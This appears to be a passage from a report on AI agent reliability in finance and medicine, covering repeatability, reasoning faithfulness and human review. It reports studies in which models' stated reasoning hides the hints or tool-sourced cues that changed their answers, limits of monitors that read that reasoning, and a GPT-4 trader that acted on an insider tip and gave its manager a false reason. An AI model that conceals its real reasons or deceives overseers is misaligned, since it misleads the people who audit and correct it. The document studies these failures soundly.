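### Whether repeatability predicts accuracy

For a single agent, repeatability helps predict which cases it gets right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran each of four models ten times on 200 questions that required searching several documents. When a model used no more than two different sequences of actions on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Yagubyan found a similar pattern in 1,140 runs of older models on office tasks such as scheduling meetings. Where a model's tool sequences were most alike, it was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% elsewhere.

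Much of the relationship between consistency and accuracy comes from question difficulty, because an easy question tends to have both an obvious path and an obvious answer. On the easy questions in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, the accuracy advantage of consistent runs fell to between 7 and 17 percentage points for three of the models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agreement is still useful because a bank doesn't know in advance which alerts will be hard for its agent. Three of the models were 74% to 82% accurate on a single run. When they answered only if three runs agreed, their accuracy rose to between 87% and 88%, but they left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same rule raised accuracy by only about one point. Taking the majority answer of three runs, which leaves nothing unanswered, added at most two points for any model.

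Yagubyan found no clear relationship between an agent's accuracy and whether it gave its tools the same inputs on each run, and concluded that varying the inputs is harmless. But a study of only 19 tasks could easily miss a weak relationship. Some inputs clearly matter, since an agent that screens the furniture importer instead of the payee has checked the wrong company, even though it used the right tool.

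Comparisons between different systems give a less encouraging answer. In each pair below, the more repeatable system comes first.

| Task | System | Repeatability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading electrocardiograms | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73 (kappa) | 52.3% |
| Reading electrocardiograms | ERNIE 5.0 | 0.03 (kappa) | 64.9% |
| Authorizing banking actions | Typed-choice gate | 98.7% | 54.5% |
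| Authorizing banking actions | Generative gate | 93.1% | 82.6% |
| Physicians' tasks | Grok-4.20 | At least 87% | 5.3% |
| Physicians' tasks | GPT-5.5 | At most 72% | 46.3% |

Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, showed 13 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to five models five times each. They measured repeatability with kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. ERNIE was the most accurate model but the least repeatable, and the most repeatable model was the least accurate. Kappa can exaggerate inconsistency when most answers are the same, so ERNIE may have been steadier than its score suggests. However, ChatGPT-5.3 was almost as accurate as ERNIE (64.4%) and had a kappa of 0.61, so a model doesn't have to give up repeatability to be accurate.

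A program that gave the most common answer to every question about the electrocardiograms would have been right 75.6% of the time, more often than any of the five models. It would also have been perfectly repeatable, but useless to a cardiologist because it would have missed the abnormal findings.

Other studies of medical images also find that a more repeatable system isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each checked the same X-rays for hand fractures five times. Each model was right all five times or wrong all five times on about two thirds of the cases (68% and 69%). But GPT-5 Pro was right all five times on 46% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 15%. In *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts*, which used dental and jaw X-rays, MANUS was the most accurate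 system and ChatGPT the most repeatable.

The broadest comparison, by Rabanser and colleagues, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs out of five, but the maximum of 1 if it fails all five.

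Making a particular model more repeatable won't necessarily make it more accurate either, as DeepSWE-preview's worse results at temperature zero showed.

### How a small model can repeat a mistake

A model repeats an answer when that answer scores so far above the alternatives that random sampling or rounding is unlikely to change the result. A wrong answer can have as large a lead as a right one. A small model might learn a crude pattern, such as investigating every modest discrepancy, and apply it consistently. A larger model that also detects a reason to escalate might score investigating and escalating almost equally and vary between them.

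Khatchadourian gives an example of a small model repeating a mistake. Granite 4.1 3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, compared financial records under a rule that required it to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. In one case the difference was 2,000 cents, but on all three runs the model made the same tool calls and answered "investigate" instead of escalating. More runs would probably have produced the same wrong answer, but checking one answer against the rule was enough to reveal the error.

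An agent can also be repeatable because it does very little. In the original experiments, an older Granite model never called a tool and worked only from the text of the compliance alerts. It had the same recorded decision on all eight runs of all 50 cases. A bank that judged agents by repeatability would have given this model a perfect score, even though it never checked the sanctions list.

The typed-choice gate in the table made the same kind of error more often. A gate is a program that decides whether an agent's proposed action should go ahead. Khatchadourian tested two gates three times on each of 108 invented banking situations. The generative gate was a general-purpose language model, and the typed-choice gate was a service that returned only a category and its probabilities. The correct answer was to allow the action, block it, or send it for review if evidence was missing. For example,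 if a gate is given a referral offer's expiry date but not today's date, it should send the request for review.

The typed-choice gate was wrong all three times in 46 situations, and the generative gate in 9. The typed-choice gate approved 36 of 108 requests that lacked necessary evidence and blocked 40 of 107 that the rules permitted. But it never approved a forbidden action, while the generative gate did so twice in 103 requests. These results apply to these two products on constructed cases and don't show that one type of gate is generally better.

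As a model becomes more repeatable, reruns may reveal a smaller share of its errors. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate and more consistent than Llama 3.1 70B. But 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its runs mostly followed the same path, compared with 25% of Llama's. A bank that reran Claude and sent only the inconsistent cases to staff would have missed most of Claude's errors.

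## Whether stated reasons and human review can be relied on

If an agent makes the same mistake on every run, rerunning it won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to find it by reading the agent's stated reasoning or checking its work. All four positions depend on this kind of review to some degree. A drug factory that keeps language models out of critical steps may still use them elsewhere if qualified staff check the output, and a bank that relies on fixed logic still sends unusual alerts to investigators.

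Neither a model's stated reasons nor human review is reliable by itself. In experiments, models' stated reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, and clinicians often accept wrong advice from AI.

### Hints that change the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can't observe directly what caused an answer, so they add an influence of their own and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open models:

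1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It receives the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors option C.
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the best-known study of this kind, used six types of hint. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When further training made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A longer explanation is not necessarily more complete, since reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned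 it.

Young's own results, from March 2026, are better but uneven. In 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. An agent that can see its past decisions about a customer is in a similar position to a model given the second hint.

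These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and probably a more lenient judge. When Young classified the same cases with a mixture of keyword searches and other judges, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one Qwen model's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. The studies show that omissions are common, but a bank couldn't use either study's figures to predict how often its own agent would omit something.

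*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that such tests treat single runs as definitive, although answers and explanations vary between runs. A model that switched to the hinted answer might have switched without the hint. Chance probably explains little of Young's overall result. If 5% of answers changed on a rerun and were spread evenly across the other three options, about 1.7% of runs would match the hint by chance, but about 34% of runs matched it. The objection still matters for individual decisions, because one rerun can't establish why an agent refused a particular applicant.

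### Influences that arrive through tools

Agents get much of their information from tools, and models seem to be worse at reporting influences that come from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on questions where the context revealed a person's preferences, such as their political views. The context either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. The same text was placed either in the user's message or in a tool's result.

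All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer in their reasoning when the preference came from a tool result rather than a user message, or when they had to infer it. The share of answers that followed the preference without recording that decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. The study tested preferences rather than facts about bank customers, but it suggests that if an old email in the furniture importer's file calls the firm "difficult", and this leads the agent to escalate the payment, the agent's reasoning may not mention it.

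Simple instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between reporting influences in tool results and reporting those in user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, it did so mainly because they got worse at reporting influences in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning made little difference.

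A second model that reads the transcript can detect some of these influences. Given one transcript in which a preference had shaped the answer and one in which it hadn't, the monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the first higher 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it the reasoning as well as the question, context and answer improved this by only one or two points when the preference was in the user's message, and had no detectable benefit when the preference came from a tool.

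Some evidence also comes from finance, though it involves older models. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, received an insider tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. In another study they cite, models' explanations of which inputs had mattered in financial classification tasks did not match what drove their answers.

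### What providers reveal

An auditor may not be able to see a model's reasoning. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the OLMo-Think family expose it, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have generally given customers summaries of their closed models' reasoning instead of the full text.

The final answer usually contains much less than the reasoning. Using a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search can mislead, since "professor" may appear in a sentence that rejects the professor's view, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. A bank that runs an open model should therefore store the reasoning as well as the answer, because it can give investigators a lead even if it isn't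 proof.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Suppose an agent refuses the importer's owner a personal loan and explains that the owner has not been in the job long enough. A US lender must give the reasons it actually used. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the official commentary on Regulation B also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender that copies the agent's explanation into the notice may unknowingly break both requirements, because the length of employment may be correct and sound like a good reason even though a line in a bank statement caused the refusal.

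The lender therefore needs other evidence for the reason. It can change a fact and rerun the case, check the explanation against the evidence the agent retrieved, or use a fixed rule to make the decision and take the reason from the rule.

### Changing one fact and rerunning

To learn whether the agent would still have refused if the owner had been in the job for five years instead of one, a lender whose agent's decisions vary between runs has to run both versions of the application many times. The same is true of the explanations that the GDPR requires. The lender would need about 80 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 80% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level.

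A harder problem is that one fact's effect on the risk score can depend on the applicant's other facts. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. It replaces the applicant's facts, in every possible order, with those of an approved reference profile and averages how much each replacement changes the risk score. The facts with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

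In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent applications for credit add 2.5.

| Fact | Points under the averaging method | Fall in the score if only this fact improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
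| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the recent applications, although improving either of the other facts would lower the score more. If the lender had recorded the owner's use of credit wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the owner to check that record.

Changing one fact at a time avoids this mistake but makes the opposite one. Suppose the score includes one penalty for late payments, a short credit history, or both, and the owner has both. Improving either one leaves the penalty in place, so neither fact appears to matter. The lender could also change facts in pairs, but an application with ten facts has 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, and each may need dozens of runs.

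### Checking claims against the evidence

The lender or bank can also check whether the agent's statements are true. Khatchadourian defines a simple measure:

support = supported claims ÷ checkable claims

Suppose the agent dismisses the importer's $48,000 payment and explains that the payee is not on the sanctions list, the importer has imported furniture for ten years, and the amount is in line with its usual payments. The records support the first two claims but not the third, because the importer usually pays about $10,000. The explanation scores 2/3, or 67%.

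Software that only looks for matching names and numbers would make mistakes here. It would accept the false sentence "this payment is below the $25,000 limit" because the limit is correct. Khatchadourian also warns against giving a perfect score to an explanation that makes no checkable claims or whose evidence is missing.

A score of 100% shows that the agent invented nothing, but not that the stated facts caused the decision. The agent might have dismissed the alert because the note about a spring order sounded routine, and then listed three true facts about the importer. The measure also does not account for anything the explanation leaves out. It is therefore more useful to a doctor checking a recommendation than to a lender writing a refusal notice.

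### Taking the reason from the rule

When fixed logic makes the decision, the program can report exactly which rule applied, so nobody has to infer the cause. But if a language model then turns the result into a letter, it may leave out something important. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) analyzed 141,750 explanations that 20 models wrote for refusals under seven sets of rules, including US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid.

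In one example, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact alone would have disqualified the family. The model's explanation cited the assets and the correct regulation but didn't mention the home. If the family followed the explanation, reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again.

Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% left out so much that no change to the facts they mentioned would have reversed the refusal. A language model that graded whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations, but a strong model found the problem when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. The leading models did much better than the small ones. Their explanations offered a way to reverse 92% to 99% of the refusals that had several reasons. Asking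 for every applicable rule helped the open models that had room to improve.

A simpler remedy is for the lender to have the program list every rule that would have caused a refusal and to use the language model only to improve the wording. The list still can't reveal factual errors, such as the agent counting one of the owner's debts twice.

### Approval and monitoring

The OCC's framework distinguishes between approving each output and monitoring with the power to intervene. These two kinds of human control catch different errors. If approval were required, an investigator would look at the importer's case before the bank dismissed the alert. A supervisor monitoring figures for thousands of alerts might notice that dismissals had doubled since Monday.

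Monitoring takes much less time per case than approval, but it depends on a visible signal, and the supervisor may notice the problem only after the bank has released the payment. It is better suited to reversible decisions and to errors that form a pattern. Approval can stop a single unusual error, but only if the reviewer notices it. Most experiments resemble approval, because a clinician sees the AI's advice and then makes the decision.

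### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

The largest effect comes from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
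|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the system's suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated, and radiologists would probably stop trusting a real one that was wrong 30% of the time.

Training people to use AI doesn't eliminate the effect either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those offered recommendations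 with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the cases that contained them was about 28 points.

Explanations can make human review better or worse, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

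Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But they did not reject wrong diagnoses more often. They accepted about 30% of them, compared with 25% to 31% in the diagnosis-only group. Radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses accepted the first one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

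Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the AI's higher accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. An analysis that adjusted for this still favored the step-by-step format, but Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. The trial therefore supports giving radiologists step-by-step advice, but it is weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps them catch errors.

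### Financial alerts and insurance claims

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on people who review agents' recommendations about financial alerts or insurance claims. The clinical results may not transfer. A bank investigator can check a sanctions list for a definite answer, which is easier than judging an ambiguous scan. But an investigator may review many more cases, and far fewer of them will contain errors.

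Suppose an agent wrongly dismisses 1 alert in 200, and an investigator spends six minutes checking each dismissal. The investigator will see a wrong dismissal about once every 20 hours. In the clinical studies above, 20% to 50% of the advice was wrong. Reviewers who almost never find an error may stop looking carefully, so those studies could underestimate how many errors reviewers at a bank would miss.

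In an older example from insurance, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they rejected over two months with the help of an automated system. Cigna disputed the account. The system compared claims with lists of accepted treatments and was not an agent, and the figures don't show how many of the refusals were wrong. But a doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a signature after such a review gives almost no information about the patient.

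### Ways to improve review

The most direct improvement is to show reviewers the source records. A summary that reads "sanctions check clear" looks the same whether the agent screened the payee or the importer. If reviewers can also see the name the agent submitted and the result it received, they can tell in seconds if it screened the wrong party. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which indirectly supports this approach. The records should come from the tools' logs, since the agent's account of its sources may be incomplete.

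Warnings about particular cases can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them with 72 doctors who received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a colored traffic light and a rating produced by three other language models. The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial can't show which cue helped. A traffic light may also be green for a wrong answer, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

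Reviewers can write down their own judgment before they see the agent's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order with 70 US clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

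This is not strong evidence against independent judgment, because the AI alone scored 87%, so relying on it was usually a good idea, and nobody planted errors to see who would catch them. The trial also showed that the AI's opinion has to be independent. When clinicians answered first, the system could see their answers, and its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A bank should therefore have the agent finish its work before the investigator's view enters the system, because their agreement means little if the agent has already seen that view.

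An organization can measure how well reviewers catch errors by mixing cases with known errors into their work. Airports test security staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a bank plants 60 wrong dismissals in a month and its investigators catch 45, their catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and the bank must remove them before they take effect. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, though none of these trials tested that.

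Reviewers also need enough time. Clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent about 11 minutes on each case. Suppose a bank has five investigators, each working seven hours a day, who together have to approve 1,000 dismissals a day, which leaves about two minutes for each. If opening and reading the source records takes five minutes, they can properly review only 420 a day. The bank must then hire more staff, let some dismissals through without review, or leave the rest in a queue. If it asks the same five people to approve all 1,000, it will record a human decision on every alert even though most received no real check.

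### When imperfect checks still reduce errors

Supporters of explanations and human review can reply that neither has to be perfect to be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this argument for explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They also criticize hint experiments, which become less informative as models improve and are less easily misled by the hints. Their own test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

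For example, a model predicts whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model's accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

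But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five models predicting the next case got it wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues' results therefore support using explanations to decide what to investigate or test next, but not sending one to a refused applicant as the actual reason.

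Whether human review reduces errors depends on how often the agent is wrong. Let e be the agent's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of its correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose reviewers correct half of an agent's errors and wrongly change 5% of its correct decisions. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 14%. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, review raises the error rate to about 5.5%. These reviewers reduce total errors only if the agent is wrong more than about 9% of the time. An organization can estimate both rates for its own staff by including test cases in which the agent's decision is already known to be right or wrong.

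Clinical trials give some support to this reasoning. In Everett and colleagues' trial, AI raised clinicians' scores from 75% to between 82% and 85%. The AI scored 87% by itself, so adding clinicians did not improve on it, although the difference between the AI alone and clinicians using it could be due to chance. An improvement in people's performance with AI therefore doesn't show that adding a person makes the AI safer.

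Reviewing a very accurate agent can still be worthwhile if some errors matter much more than others. Suppose the agent dismisses 10,000 alerts and 100 of those dismissals are wrong. The same reviewers would catch 50 of them and needlessly escalate 495 legitimate payments. They would make more errors than they corrected, but a bank might reasonably accept about ten extra investigations for each suspicious payment it stopped. Reviewing the agent's escalations could do more harm than good, because a suspicious payment that a reviewer wrongly dismissed would probably not be checked again.
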